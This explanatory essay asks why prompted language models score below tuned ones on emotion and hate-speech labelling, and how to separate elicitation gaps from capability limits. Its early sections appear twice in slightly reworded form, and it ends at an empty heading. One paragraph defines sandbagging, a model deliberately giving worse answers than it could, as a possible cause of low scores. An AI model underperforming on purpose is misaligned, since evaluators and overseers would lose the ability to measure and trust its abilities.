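# Why prompted language models score below tuned ones on labelling tasks, and how to tell a failure to elicit an ability from a lack of it

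## What is compared when a prompted model loses to a tuned one?

In a labelling task, a model assigns each text one or more categories from a fixed list, such as the emotion of a line of dialogue or the type of hate speech in a post. Researchers often give such tasks to a large language model with only written instructions. On most benchmarks, these prompted models score below models tuned on examples that people have labelled, as Šuppa and Kopčan note in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026). The score measures how often a model's labels match those that particular people chose under particular rules, and the tuned model was trained on many of those choices. A lower score therefore sometimes, but not always, means that the prompted model understands the text less well.

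*MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of about 13,000 utterances from the sitcom *Friends*, labels the line "Great, now he is waving back" as disgust, and only that answer counts as correct. The annotators watched the video clip, in which the speaker frowns and talks in a flat tone. A model that receives only the transcript has good grounds to answer joy, which the paper itself lists as the emotion for the words alone. *JMI at SemEval 2024 Task 3* (2024), an entry in a competition on emotions in conversation, used a prompt for *Friends* dialogue under which sarcastic comments may count as neutral, so a model that recognised the sarcasm and followed that prompt could answer neutral.

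Disgust is the reference label here, meaning the label in the dataset that decides whether a model's answer counts as right. Many papers call it the gold label. Annotators often work from a codebook, a document that defines each category and gives examples and rules on what to include and exclude. An annotation convention is a rule the annotators followed that the label's name does not state. MELD has at least one, which is that annotators judge the emotion from the clip, not from the transcript. Seeing the clip changes even people's answers. For the line "This guy fell asleep!", annotators of an earlier version, who had only the transcripts, could agree only on "non-neutral", while those who saw the video settled on anger.

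Other conventions concern what a category means. In one hate-speech dataset that Šuppa and Kopčan re-ran, annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote in-group supremacy and hate groups. A prompted model that was not given this rule applied the label to 85 test posts, compared with 150 in the reference labels.

Prompted models often disagree with the reference labels. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MELT*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o relabel 1,797 of MELD's test lines from text alone, and its answer differed from the reference label on 47.5% of them. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Equipped with Emotional Dialogue Capabilities?*, discuss an example from another dataset in which a patient tells a doctor about a terrible headache. ChatGPT labelled the emotion as sadness, but the reference label is neutral. They don't call either answer wrong, and attribute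 the difference to differing standards.

### Two meanings of "instruction-tuned"

Papers on this subject use "instruction-tuned" in two ways, and a reader who confuses them will misread the comparison. General instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks written as instructions, so that it learns to follow instructions. Nearly every chat model has had it. Task-specific tuning trains a model on labelled examples from the same dataset that researchers then test it on. When they write those examples as instructions, they may call this instruction tuning too. The full title of *JMI at SemEval 2024 Task 3* contrasts "in-context learning with GPT" with "instruction-tuned Llama models". The GPT models had certainly had general instruction tuning, so the contrast makes sense only if "instruction-tuned" refers to training on the task.

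General tuning can matter a great deal, even without any labels from the dataset. In *Affect Recognition in Conversations Using Large Language Models*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared LLaMA-7B, a raw language model from Meta, with Alpaca-7B, the same model trained further on 52,000 examples of following instructions. On one set of customer-style dialogues, LLaMA's weighted F1 (an average of per-class scores that gives common classes more weight) was 0.3 out of 100, and Alpaca's was 44.6. LLaMA scored so low because it answered "neutral" almost every time, and the metric excluded that class. When a prompted chat model loses to a "tuned" one, both have usually had general tuning, and the difference at issue is that the tuned model was also trained on the dataset's own labels.

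Zero-shot prompting gives a model the instructions, the list of labels and the text to be labelled. Few-shot prompting adds a few labelled examples, which show the model some of the annotators' choices without changing its weights. Zhao and colleagues doubt that a handful of examples can convey an intricate set of guidelines.

On the tuned side, the usual method for training a large model with limited compute is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀, of size m × n, and adds a trainable product AB, where A is m × r, B is r × n and r is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers and keeps the original 16.8 million fixed. An older alternative is to fine-tune an encoder such as RoBERTa, a much smaller model that turns a text into a list of numbers and does not generate text. Researchers add a layer with one output per label and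 train the whole model on the dataset. The encoder takes no instructions, so it learns the categories from labelled examples.

*Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer kind of model, the typed decision model, which takes some evidence, a question and a fixed set of options, and returns a probability for every option in a single pass, with no generated text to parse. The best-known example is Jev, from the company TypeSafe. Such a model cannot lose points by answering in prose or inventing a category, so it helps separate format errors from other causes of low scores. Šuppa and Kopčan found that Jev with a prompt alone still scored below the published methods on most of their test sets, so format errors evidently don't explain the whole gap.

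The cleanest comparison is between a prompted model and a tuned copy of it, run on the same test items with the same inputs. Published comparisons often differ in more than the tuning. On the emotion dataset IEMOCAP, Feng and colleagues compared text-only language models with a trained system that also received audio features. They concede that comparing prompted models with the best trained ones is not the fairest test. Some of the gap comes from the trained system's access to audio, not from labels or prompts.

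### What the tuned model has seen

Even when the inputs are equal, training on the dataset's own labels gives the tuned model several kinds of information that a zero-shot prompt usually leaves out.

- Label frequencies. MELD and another dataset, EmoryNLP, both draw on *Friends*, yet neutral makes up 48% of the first and 30% of the second, according to Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*. Nobody could work out those shares from the scripts.
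- The output format. In a test with four categories of dialogue act, Zhao and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes returned labels outside the list. A model that has trained on the exact label strings has much less room for this.
- Unstated rules, like the one about hate groups above.
- Typical texts. About 42% of the utterances in MELD have fewer than five words. A tuned model has met many a bare "yeah" or "okay" together with the label it received.
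- Annotators' habits, meaning regularities in their choices that nobody made into a rule. EmoryNLP includes the label "peaceful", and *Deep Emotion Recognition in Textual Conversations* (2022) gives a line that carries it: "What a coincidence, I listen in my sleep." Four prompted models in the tests of Ben Khalifa and colleagues reached an F1 of only 0.03 to 0.11 on this label, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

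Most of this is information about the dataset, which even a person who reads emotions well would lack on their first day of labelling. The gap between the tuned and prompted scores reflects both what the tuned model has learned about the dataset and any improvement in its ability to do the task, and we can't tell from the gap alone how much each contributes.

In a few cases one can see the effect of the information in labelled examples. Šuppa and Kopčan took a dataset on the time order of events in news, on which Jev scored 54.3 and the published method 68.6. They used 400 labelled examples to fit one fixed correction per class to Jev's probabilities, without changing the model or the question. The score rose to 60.0, closing about 40% of the gap. The corrections only adjust how readily each label is chosen and contain no information about events or time.

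*CLUE* (2026) offers less direct evidence. One of its baselines is the open model Qwen3.5 (9B), tuned on labels from Mandarin conversations. Tuning raised its weighted F1 for emotion from 43 to 58 on held-out Mandarin data, and from 46 to 56 on Japanese data from the same collection programme, though the training set had no Japanese. The score stayed at 56 on MELD and slipped from 18 to 17 on a different Chinese dataset. If the model had become better at reading emotions in general, those two scores should have risen as well. Learning one programme's way of labelling would produce roughly this pattern, but so could other things the Mandarin and Japanese sets share, such as the kinds of conversation they contain, so I would not rely on it heavily.

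## What is compared when a prompted model loses to a tuned one?

In a labelling task, a model assigns each text one or more categories from a fixed list, such as the emotion of a line of dialogue or the type of hate speech in a post. Researchers often give large language models these tasks with only written instructions. On most benchmarks, these prompted models score below models trained on examples that people have already labelled, as Šuppa and Kopčan note in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026). A lower score sometimes means that the prompted model understands the text less well. But the score measures how often a model's labels match those that particular people chose under particular rules, and the tuned model was trained on many of those choices.

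*MELD* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of about 13,000 utterances from the sitcom *Friends*, labels the line "Great, now he is waving back" as disgust, and only that answer counts as correct. The annotators watched the video clip, in which the speaker frowns and talks in a flat tone. Poria and colleagues list joy as the emotion of the words alone, so a model that receives only the transcript has good reason to answer joy. *JMI at SemEval 2024 Task 3* (2024), an entry in a competition on emotions in conversation, used a prompt for *Friends* dialogue under which sarcastic comments may count as neutral. A model following that prompt could recognise the sarcasm and answer neutral.

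Disgust is the reference label here, meaning the dataset's label that decides whether a model's answer counts as right. Many papers call this the gold label. Annotators often work from a codebook, a document that defines each category, with examples and rules for what to include and exclude. An annotation convention is a rule the annotators followed that the label's name does not state. MELD has at least one such convention, which is to judge the emotion from the clip, not from the transcript. Even people answer differently when they see the clip. Annotators of an earlier version, who had only the transcripts, could agree only that the line "This guy fell asleep!" was "non-neutral", while those who saw the video settled on anger.

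Other conventions concern what a category means. In one hate-speech dataset that Šuppa and Kopčan re-ran, annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote in-group supremacy and hate groups. A prompted model that was not given this rule applied the label to 85 test posts, compared with 150 in the reference labels.

Prompted models often disagree with the reference labels. In *MELT*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o relabel 1,797 of MELD's test lines from text alone, and its answer differed from the reference label on 47.5% of them. In *Is ChatGPT Equipped with Emotional Dialogue Capabilities?*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined individual answers in another dataset. In one example, a patient tells a doctor about a terrible headache. ChatGPT answered sadness, but the reference label is neutral. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues call neither answer wrong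 and attribute the difference to differing standards.

### Two meanings of "instruction-tuned"

"Instruction-tuned" has two meanings in papers on this subject, and a reader who confuses them will misread the comparison. General instruction tuning trains a model to follow instructions, using many tasks written as instructions. Nearly every chat model has had it. Task-specific tuning trains a model on labelled examples from the same dataset it is later tested on, and researchers may also call this instruction tuning when they write the examples as instructions. The full title of *JMI at SemEval 2024 Task 3* sets "in-context learning with GPT" beside "instruction-tuned Llama models". GPT chat models have also had general instruction tuning, so the distinction makes sense only if "instruction-tuned" here means trained on the task.

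General tuning can improve scores a great deal without using any labels from the dataset. In *Affect Recognition in Conversations Using Large Language Models*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared LLaMA-7B, a raw language model from Meta, with Alpaca-7B, the same model after training on 52,000 demonstrations of instruction-following. On one set of information-seeking dialogues, weighted F1 (an average of per-class scores that gives common classes more weight) was 0.3 out of 100 for LLaMA and 44.6 for Alpaca. LLaMA scored so low because it almost always answered "neutral", a class the metric excluded. Chat models have already had general tuning, so when a prompted one loses to a "tuned" model, the difference is usually that the tuned model was trained on the dataset's own labels, in addition to any general tuning.

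Zero-shot prompting gives a model the instructions, the list of labels and the text to label. Few-shot prompting adds a few labelled examples, which show the model some of the annotators' choices but do not change its weights. Zhao and colleagues doubt that a handful of examples can convey an intricate set of guidelines.

On the tuned side, the usual way to train a large model with limited computing resources is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It freezes each weight matrix W₀, of size m × n, and adds a trainable product AB, where A is m × r, B is r × n and r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers and leaves the original 16.8 million fixed. Fine-tuned encoders are an older alternative. An encoder such as RoBERTa is a much smaller model that turns a text into a list of numbers rather than generating text. Researchers add a layer with one output per label and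 train the whole model on the dataset. The encoder doesn't take instructions, so it has to learn the categories from labelled examples.

*Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design, the typed decision model, which takes some evidence, a question and a fixed set of options, and returns a probability for every option in a single pass, with no generated text to parse. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, popularised the design. Such a model cannot lose points by answering in prose or inventing a category, so it helps separate format errors from other causes of a low score. Format errors evidently don't explain the whole gap, since Šuppa and Kopčan found that Jev with a prompt alone still scored below the published methods on most of their test sets.

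The cleanest comparison would be to prompt a model, tune a copy of it, and test both on the same items with the same inputs. Published comparisons often don't do this. On the emotion dataset IEMOCAP, Feng and colleagues compared prompted text-only language models with a trained system that also received audio features. They concede that comparing prompted models with the best trained ones is not the fairest test. Some of the gap may come from the audio rather than from labels or prompts.

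### What the tuned model has seen

Even when the inputs are equal, training on the dataset's own labels gives the tuned model several things that a zero-shot prompt usually leaves out.

- Label frequencies. MELD and another dataset, EmoryNLP, both draw on *Friends*, yet neutral makes up 48% of MELD and 30% of EmoryNLP, according to Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*. Nobody could work out those shares from the scripts.
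- The output format. In a test with four categories of dialogue act, Zhao and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes returned labels outside the list. A model that has trained on the exact label strings has much less room for this.
- Unstated rules, like the one about hate groups above.
- Typical texts. About 42% of the utterances in MELD have fewer than five words. A tuned model has met many such scraps together with the labels they received.
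- Annotators' habits, meaning regularities in their choices that nobody made into a rule. EmoryNLP includes the label "peaceful", and *Deep Emotion Recognition in Textual Conversations* (2022) gives a line that carries it: "What a coincidence, I listen in my sleep." Four prompted models in the tests of Ben Khalifa and colleagues reached an F1 of only 0.03 to 0.11 on this label, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

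Most of this is information about a dataset, which even a person who reads emotions well would lack on the first day of the job. The difference between a tuned and a prompted score therefore combines what the tuned model has learned about the dataset with whatever it has learned to do better, and the difference alone does not show how much each contributes.

In a few cases, the effect of this information can be seen directly. Šuppa and Kopčan took a dataset on the time order of events in news, on which Jev scored 54.3 and the published method 68.6. Using 400 labelled examples, they fitted one fixed correction per class to Jev's probabilities, without changing the model or the question. The score rose to 60.0, which closed about 40% of the gap. The correction contains nothing about events or time, so the gain came entirely from adjusting how readily Jev gives each label.

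*CLUE* (2026) gives less direct evidence that tuning can fit a model to one programme's way of labelling. One of its baselines is Qwen3.5 (9B), an open model, tuned on labels from Mandarin conversations. Tuning raised weighted F1 for emotion from 43 to 58 on Mandarin test data, and from 46 to 56 on Japanese data from the same collection programme, though the training set had no Japanese. The score stayed at 56 on MELD and fell from 18 to 17 on a different Chinese dataset. A broad improvement in reading emotions should have raised those two scores as well, whereas a better fit to the programme's way of labelling would produce roughly this pattern. Other things the Mandarin and Japanese sets share, such as the kinds of conversation they contain, might also explain it. But the full training method in *CLUE*, which also rewards the model for inferences it can support from the conversation, raised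 the MELD score by about 3 points over the untuned model, so some of what training adds seems to carry over beyond that programme's data.

### Protocol mismatch and elicitation gap

A protocol mismatch occurs when a model answers by different rules from those people use to label the dataset and score its answers. The difference can be in what a category means, what evidence the annotators had, or what form an answer must take.

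The elicitation gap is an amount of score. Write S(p) for what a model scores under prompt p, and S* for the most it could score with the ability it already has, under the best possible prompt. The elicitation gap is S* − S(p). If T is the score of the same model after task-specific tuning, then

T − S(p) = [S* − S(p)] + [T − S*].

The first bracket is the elicitation gap. The second is whatever tuning adds beyond that, including new skill and regularities of the dataset that no practical prompt would convey. If T comes from a different model, such as a RoBERTa classifier, the second bracket also includes every difference between the two models. Nobody can observe S* directly. The best prompt anyone has tried gives a lower bound on it, so the elicitation gap may be larger than estimated.

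A mismatch often causes an elicitation gap, but either can occur without the other. If a prompt stated the hate-group rule and the model then applied it correctly, the points it gained would have been part of its elicitation gap. No wording can remove the mismatch for the waving line, because telling a text-only model to judge by the speaker's face does not put the frown into the transcript. There can also be an elicitation gap with no mismatch, for instance when a prompt states every rule but demands an instant answer to a question that the model would get right after a few steps of reasoning.

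*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a case where the instructions were at fault. A model using a codebook for credit-claiming statements put too many substantive statements into the fallback category, "Descriptive". Replacing the category names with anonymous ones changed little, which suggests the names were not the cause. Revising the definition of "Descriptive", while keeping the rest of the annotation set-up the same, reduced the targeted errors on 321 held-out items. The model had not changed, so it must already have had the ability to do better when it was using the old codebook.

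With a capability limit, the score stays low even when the rules, evidence and format all match and the prompting is as good as it can be. Feng and colleagues tested models on clinical interviews, where the model had to judge from a whole conversation whether the participant was depressed. They suspect that the weak few-shot results were partly due to the models' inability to handle extremely long inputs, which clearer label definitions would not fix.

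Label noise comes from the dataset. The reference label is either a mistake or one of several answers that the annotators chose among more or less by chance, so there is no rule for a prompt to state. Such noise is probably not rare in emotion data. Ben Khalifa and colleagues had four people relabel samples from four datasets, counted the original label as a fifth vote, and found strong agreement in only 35% of cases. Noise lowers a tuned model's score too, but the model can still gain from learning which labels the annotators tended to favour.

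Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, means that a model gives worse answers than it could because of what the task is for or what a good score would lead to. The lost points count towards the elicitation gap as defined above, since the model has the ability, but the cause is different. A missing rule is enough to explain why a model answers "joy" to the waving line, without any motive. If a model were sandbagging, an evaluator could state every rule in the codebook and have no particular reason to expect the score to rise.

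## How large is the gap, and where does it appear?

The broadest comparison so far is by Šuppa and Kopčan, from November 2026. They screened 18,201 papers from the main computational-linguistics conferences of 2024 to 2026 and chose 24 in which a model picks a label, a score or a ranking. For each paper, they replaced its model with Jev, the typed decision model, which received a written question and no labelled examples. They kept the paper's test items, label definitions and metric wherever the released data allowed. They took the wording of each question from the paper's own prompt or annotation guidelines and fixed it before Jev answered any test item.

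This gave them 46 test sets, all in English. They counted Jev as a replacement for the paper's method if it scored no more than half a point lower, which happened on 12 test sets. On another 17, Jev fell short of the method but kept up with the language model that the paper had prompted as a baseline. Where the paper had no such baseline, Jev had to reach 80% of the method's score to be counted in this group. It did worse on the remaining 17. On the median test set, Jev reached 86% of the published score.

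Four of the test sets show how widely the results range. Scores are out of 100.

| Test set | What the model decides | Metric | Jev, prompt only | Paper's prompted model | Paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiNose True-False | Whether a statement is true | AUC | 96.9 | none | 86.6 |
| SciPrompt arXiv | Which of 53 research topics a paper belongs to | Accuracy | 79.0 | 54.9 | 70.2 |
| EZ-STANCE A | Whether a post is for, against or neutral | Macro-F1 | 60.7 | 49.9 | 81.2 |
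| Wiki-WD | Which of 352 relations links two things in a sentence | Micro-F1 | 54.1 | none | 89.1 |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes equally, while micro-F1 is a single score calculated from all the decisions pooled together.

### Where a prompt was enough

Whether the published method had trained on the paper's own labels best separates Jev's wins from its losses. Jev matched or beat all eight methods that had not, but only 4 of the 38 that had. Two of those four had trained on only a few examples, in 5-shot and 50-shot settings. The other two had used a full training set. Jev tied one at 90.8 on sorting the sentences of medical abstracts and beat the other by 0.6 points, 91.3 to 90.7, on a set of seven scientific topics.

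On the 38 test sets with a trained method, the median shortfall in the published scores is about 15 points. This figure is rough because it mixes metrics, and some of the largest gaps depend heavily on the metric. On one set of customer requests, Jev scored 0 against the trained method's 97, although Jev's first choice was right 92.6% of the time. The metric counted how often a procedure could narrow the options to one, and the procedure failed on Jev's rounded probabilities.

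Šuppa and Kopčan also report that Jev replaced the method on 5 of the 6 test sets with two labels. In all five, the method had not been trained on the paper's labels. The method for the sixth set, LifeTox, which concerns harmful life advice, had been trained on them, and Jev lost to it by 78.4 to 96.5. The six sets therefore can't show whether prompting works better when there are only two labels.

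Jev beat none of the five methods that chose among more than 300 labels, but this is weak evidence that large label sets are harder, because all five methods had trained on labels and Jev rarely beat such methods. Even if large label sets were no harder than the others, Jev would still lose all five comparisons about half the time. The size of the losses is better evidence, since they range from 18 to 35 points, all above the median of 15. Across all the test sets, Jev's score as a share of the published score also falls as the number of possible answers grows. The median share is 0.87 where there are ten or fewer options, but only 0.61 where there are at least 100.

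Other models show much the same pattern as Jev. Šuppa and Kopčan sent the same questions on 45 of the test sets to decision models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft. These models fell in the same outcome group as Jev on 39, 41 and 37 of the sets, respectively.

Šuppa and Kopčan picked the 24 papers by hand, 15 of them because they looked hard, so "12 of 46" is not an estimate for labelling tasks in general. They had to rebuild some of the test sets. They also took each published score as fixed, though another training run might have given a different one. When they allowed for chance in the choice of test items, Jev was significantly better on 8 test sets and significantly worse on 30, and the other 8 were inconclusive. They could not tell from a task's description whether a prompt would be enough. Jev did well on some tasks with elaborate annotation guidelines and badly on many without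 them.

### Emotion in dialogue

Research on emotion in conversation mostly reports weighted F1 on the same two datasets, MELD and IEMOCAP, so its scores are easier to compare. In *Emotion Recognition Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Diatlinko, Pavlov and colleagues (2026) prompted 15 open models, all below 15 billion parameters. They gave each model the line to be labelled on its own, with earlier turns of the dialogue, with labelled examples, and with both. Ben Khalifa and colleagues prompted larger models and always gave them the whole preceding dialogue.

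The current approach to tuning goes back to InstructERC, a 2023 system by Lei and colleagues. According to the survey *Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), it puts an instruction, the dialogue history and the list of labels into one template and tunes a language model on it with LoRA. Two side tasks, identifying the speaker and predicting how an emotion affects others, teach the model about the people talking. *Do LLMs Feel?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds on InstructERC by adding written interpretations of each speaker's feelings and a training order that runs from easy dialogues to hard ones. Both systems put retrieved examples into their prompts, but the later one draws them from a larger collection that combines several datasets with newly written dialogues.

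| System on MELD | Use of MELD's labels | Weighted F1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialogueGCN (2019) | Trained | 58.1 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemma 3, 12B, single line | None | 58.8 | Diatlinko and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5, 14B, with earlier turns | None | 60.3 | Diatlinko and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS, 120B, with earlier turns | None | 60.6 | Ben Khalifa and colleagues |
| LLaMA, 70B, with earlier turns | None | 62.8 | Ben Khalifa and colleagues |
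| Qwen3, 8B, plain LoRA | Tuned | 68.7 | Li and colleagues |
| InstructERC (2023) | Tuned | 69.2 | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 8B, full method | Tuned | 70.4 | Li and colleagues |

The gap on MELD is therefore about 6 to 12 points, depending on which prompted and tuned models are compared. It is about 6 points between the best prompted model and plain LoRA, and about 12 between Diatlinko and colleagues' 60.3 and the highest published score they list, about 72. Without labels, these models do only a little better than a specialised network from 2019. None of them is a leading model of 2026, though, and a stronger one might do better.

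Tuned scores have barely moved since 2023, and adding audio hasn't raised them. A trained speech-and-text system in *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) scores 69.5, slightly below the best text-only score in the table. The annotators judged from the clip, so one might have expected audio to help more.

On IEMOCAP, Diatlinko and colleagues' best prompted model scores 73.3, which is 8 to 12 points below the systems they list as comparable, which score 81 to 85. Li and colleagues' tuned model scores only 72.0, but the two results are probably not comparable. Diatlinko and colleagues merged the categories into four, while tuned scores of around 70 usually come from the six-category version.

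The 73.3 also relied on labelled examples. For each test line, a search found the most similar lines in the labelled training data and added them to the prompt with their labels. Without labelled examples, the best score was 59.1. Adding the retrieved examples to the dialogue history raised the same model's score (Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters) by over 14 points on IEMOCAP but lowered it by 4 points on MELD. Diatlinko and colleagues attribute the difference to IEMOCAP's many near-identical lines. When the prompt already contains a very similar line with its label, the model can more or less copy the answer.

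Most other comparisons also favour tuned models, though they vary in how much labelled examples help. Meinert and Koufakou (2026), in *Do LLMs Outperform Fine-tuned Transformers in Emotion Classification?*, compared a Llama model with published scores for a tuned RoBERTa on a benchmark of several emotion datasets. Zero-shot Llama scored consistently lower, but a few examples in the prompt improved it substantially on several datasets and made it competitive on some. Biswas, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) labelled emotions in 10,000 Arabic tweets and found that trained encoders beat prompted models including GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek. In *Beyond Text*, a thesis from Emory University, LLaMA models tuned with LoRA scored well above prompted GPT models on IEMOCAP.

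### A case where tuning did not help

Nearly all of these comparisons put one model's prompted score next to a different model's tuned score. In *From Words to Wisdom*, Mim, Aeron and colleagues (2025) prompted and tuned the same model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Their data are 32 conversations among engineering students about homework. The model labelled each turn by whether the student was trying to understand something, trying to get the task done, or doing something else, with a fourth label for uncertain cases.

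Llama's best weighted F1 was 0.52 zero-shot, 0.57 with eight examples and 0.55 after tuning, so on these figures tuning did no better than a few examples. GPT-3.5 scored 0.55 zero-shot, the same as the tuned Llama.

However, those are the best results from several prompts, and picking the best favours whichever method had more tries. Mim and colleagues tuned Llama with five prompts but tried ten in each prompted setting. Over the five prompts that all three settings share, Llama averages 0.46 zero-shot, 0.50 with examples and 0.51 tuned, so tuning beats zero-shot prompting by 5 points and is about level with few-shot. They also ran the prompted Llama at a temperature of 1.5, which makes its answers fairly random, so the prompted scores might well have been higher at a lower temperature.

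Mim and colleagues suspect that the tuned model overfitted to narrow, domain-specific patterns. Another possible explanation is that the labels didn't follow a consistent rule that tuning could teach. On the six conversations that both annotators labelled, their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.45 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In 726 cases, one annotator chose "understanding" and the other "getting it done", and in 676 of these the same person chose "understanding". Most of the other conversations had a single annotator.

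### Where prompted models win

Two well-known studies seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) labelled 6,183 tweets and news articles for relevance, topic, stance and framing. Its accuracy was on average about 25 percentage points higher than that of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

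Accuracy here means agreement with research assistants the team had trained, on texts that two of them had labelled the same way. Leaving out the texts they disagreed on removes many of the hard cases. When ChatGPT judged whether a text was relevant, a choice between two labels, its accuracy ranged from 83% for tweets by members of Congress to 59% for tweets from 2023. The study also found that ChatGPT agreed with itself more often than the research assistants agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that its labels were correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

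The result fits the 24-paper comparison, in which Jev won whenever its opponent had not trained on the paper's labels. Here, the crowd workers and ChatGPT worked from the same codebook, and neither had trained on the research assistants' labels. Gilardi and colleagues did not compare ChatGPT with a classifier tuned on those labels, so their study can't show whether prompting beats tuning.

Törnberg (2024) did make that comparison, in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, and the prompted model was more accurate. The task was to guess a politician's party from a single Twitter post. On 500 American posts, GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time. BERT, an encoder of the same family as RoBERTa, reached 80.8% after training on 10,000 posts labelled by party. Three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields got 86.0% by majority vote. GPT-4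 also had the highest accuracy in each of the other ten countries, although its lead over the trained models was not significant in every country.

Here the label is a politician's party, which is a fact rather than an annotator's judgement, so BERT could not learn annotators' habits from its training set. Törnberg argues that labels made by human coders give a trained model an advantage, because it learns from the same coders' choices and is marked correct when it reproduces their errors. Without that advantage, knowledge of politics matters more. One post described a friend, neighbour and mother who might soon join the country's highest court. BERT got the party wrong, while GPT-4 answered Republican and, when asked why, named Amy Coney Barrett, whom President Trump had nominated.

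This explanation seems largely right, but it rests on one task. The result may also be partly due to comparing GPT-4 with a much smaller and older model. Törnberg chose not to fine-tune GPT-4, so the study doesn't show whether training on party labels would improve a model that already has the relevant political knowledge.

### Other differences between the two sides

The tuned and prompted models in a comparison are rarely the same size, and the tuned one is not always larger. On MELD, an 8-billion-parameter model tuned with plain LoRA beats prompted models with 70 and 120 billion parameters, so size cannot explain its lead. In Törnberg's comparison, the prompted model wins but is also larger, and its size may explain part of the win.

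Correcting for size is hard because bigger models are not reliably better at this work. *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on four political labelling tasks. A different model did best on each task, and a model with 20 billion parameters tied for the best average, while the two weakest had 70 and 72 billion. Ben Khalifa and colleagues also found a smaller model ahead on MELD, where Mistral with 7 billion parameters scored 56.4 and Qwen with 32 billion scored 52.9.

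The effort put into prompts varies just as much. In the student dialogues, GPT-3.5's zero-shot score ranged from 0.27 to 0.55 across ten prompts, a wider spread than most of the gaps between prompted and tuned models in this literature. Some of the prompts also supplied more context or definitions, so wording alone did not cause all of the spread. McLaren and colleagues found that giving the model an expert persona or asking it to reason step by step sometimes raised scores and sometimes lowered them.

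A weak prompted baseline can make the gap look much larger than it is. In one of the 24 papers, models classify the purpose of edits to scientific articles. The paper's trained method scored 84.3 and its prompted language model scored 37.0, a gap of 47 points. Jev, given one question written from the paper's definitions, scored 66.7, which reduces the gap to about 18 points. Both the model and the prompt had changed, so we can't tell which contributed more to the improvement.

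Another problem is that a language model may have read the test items during pretraining. Li and colleagues mention this for MELD, since scripts of *Friends* are widely available online. They found that Qwen3 did better than the older Qwen2.5 on MELD but worse on IEMOCAP, and gave leaked scripts as one possible reason. The differences are about a point each way, which is weak evidence, and a script does not contain MELD's emotion labels. Šuppa and Kopčan did not test any model for such leaks.

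Gilardi and colleagues tried to rule out memorisation by collecting new tweets from January 2023. ChatGPT's accuracy on relevance was 59% on these tweets and 70% on similar ones from 2020 and 2021. One would expect such a drop if the model had memorised the older tweets. They instead attributed it to the prompt, which had no examples of tweets about the suspension of particular users, and concluded that memorisation was not a major issue. The comparison can't really separate the two explanations.

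Test data that leaked into pretraining should mostly help the prompted model when its rival is an encoder with far less pretraining. If the prompted model still loses, a leak cannot be the reason, and the true gap may be larger than the measured one. Leaks are a greater concern when the prompted model wins. GPT-4 could have seen some of the politicians' posts next to their names, so Törnberg also tested it on randomly selected users, whose party is not publicly known, to check that it does about as well on them.

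## What do accuracy and weighted F1 reward?

Most of the scores compared so far on MELD and IEMOCAP are weighted F1. Weighted F1, accuracy and macro-F1 each reduce a model's right and wrong answers to one number, and each loses different information.

Suppose a test set has N texts and K classes. For each class i, let nᵢ be the number of texts with reference label i, aᵢ the number of times the model answers i, and cᵢ how many of those answers are correct.

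| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of class i | cᵢ / aᵢ | Texts of class i that the model missed |
| Recall of class i | cᵢ / nᵢ | Other texts that the model wrongly put in class i |
| F1 of class i | 2cᵢ / (aᵢ + nᵢ) | Whether the model answers i too often or too rarely |
| Accuracy | Σ cᵢ / N | Which classes the right answers come from |
| Macro-F1 | (1/K) Σ F1ᵢ | How common each class is |
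| Weighted F1 | Σ (nᵢ/N) F1ᵢ | Most of what happens in rare classes |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which simplifies to the formula in the table. Opposite mistakes can produce the same F1. MELD's test set has 1,256 neutral lines. A model that answers neutral 2,000 times and is right 1,175 times has a precision of 0.59, a recall of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.72. A model that answers neutral 800 times and is right 742 times has a precision of 0.93, a recall of 0.59 and the same F1. Judged by MELD's labels, the first model finds too little emotion and the second finds too much.

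Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, groups weighted F1 with accuracy because common classes dominate both, and finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1. Macro-F1 has the opposite weakness, since it weights rare and common classes equally. In MELD, the 50 fear lines count as much as the 1,256 neutral ones, so a few answers can noticeably change the score.

The choice of measure can decide which system wins. Opitz rescored a 2017 competition on the sentiment of tweets that had ranked 37 systems by macro recall, the unweighted average of recall across the classes. Among the top eight, one of the two joint winners would have come sixth by weighted F1, and the system that came fifth had the highest accuracy and weighted F1.

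### Answering "neutral" every time

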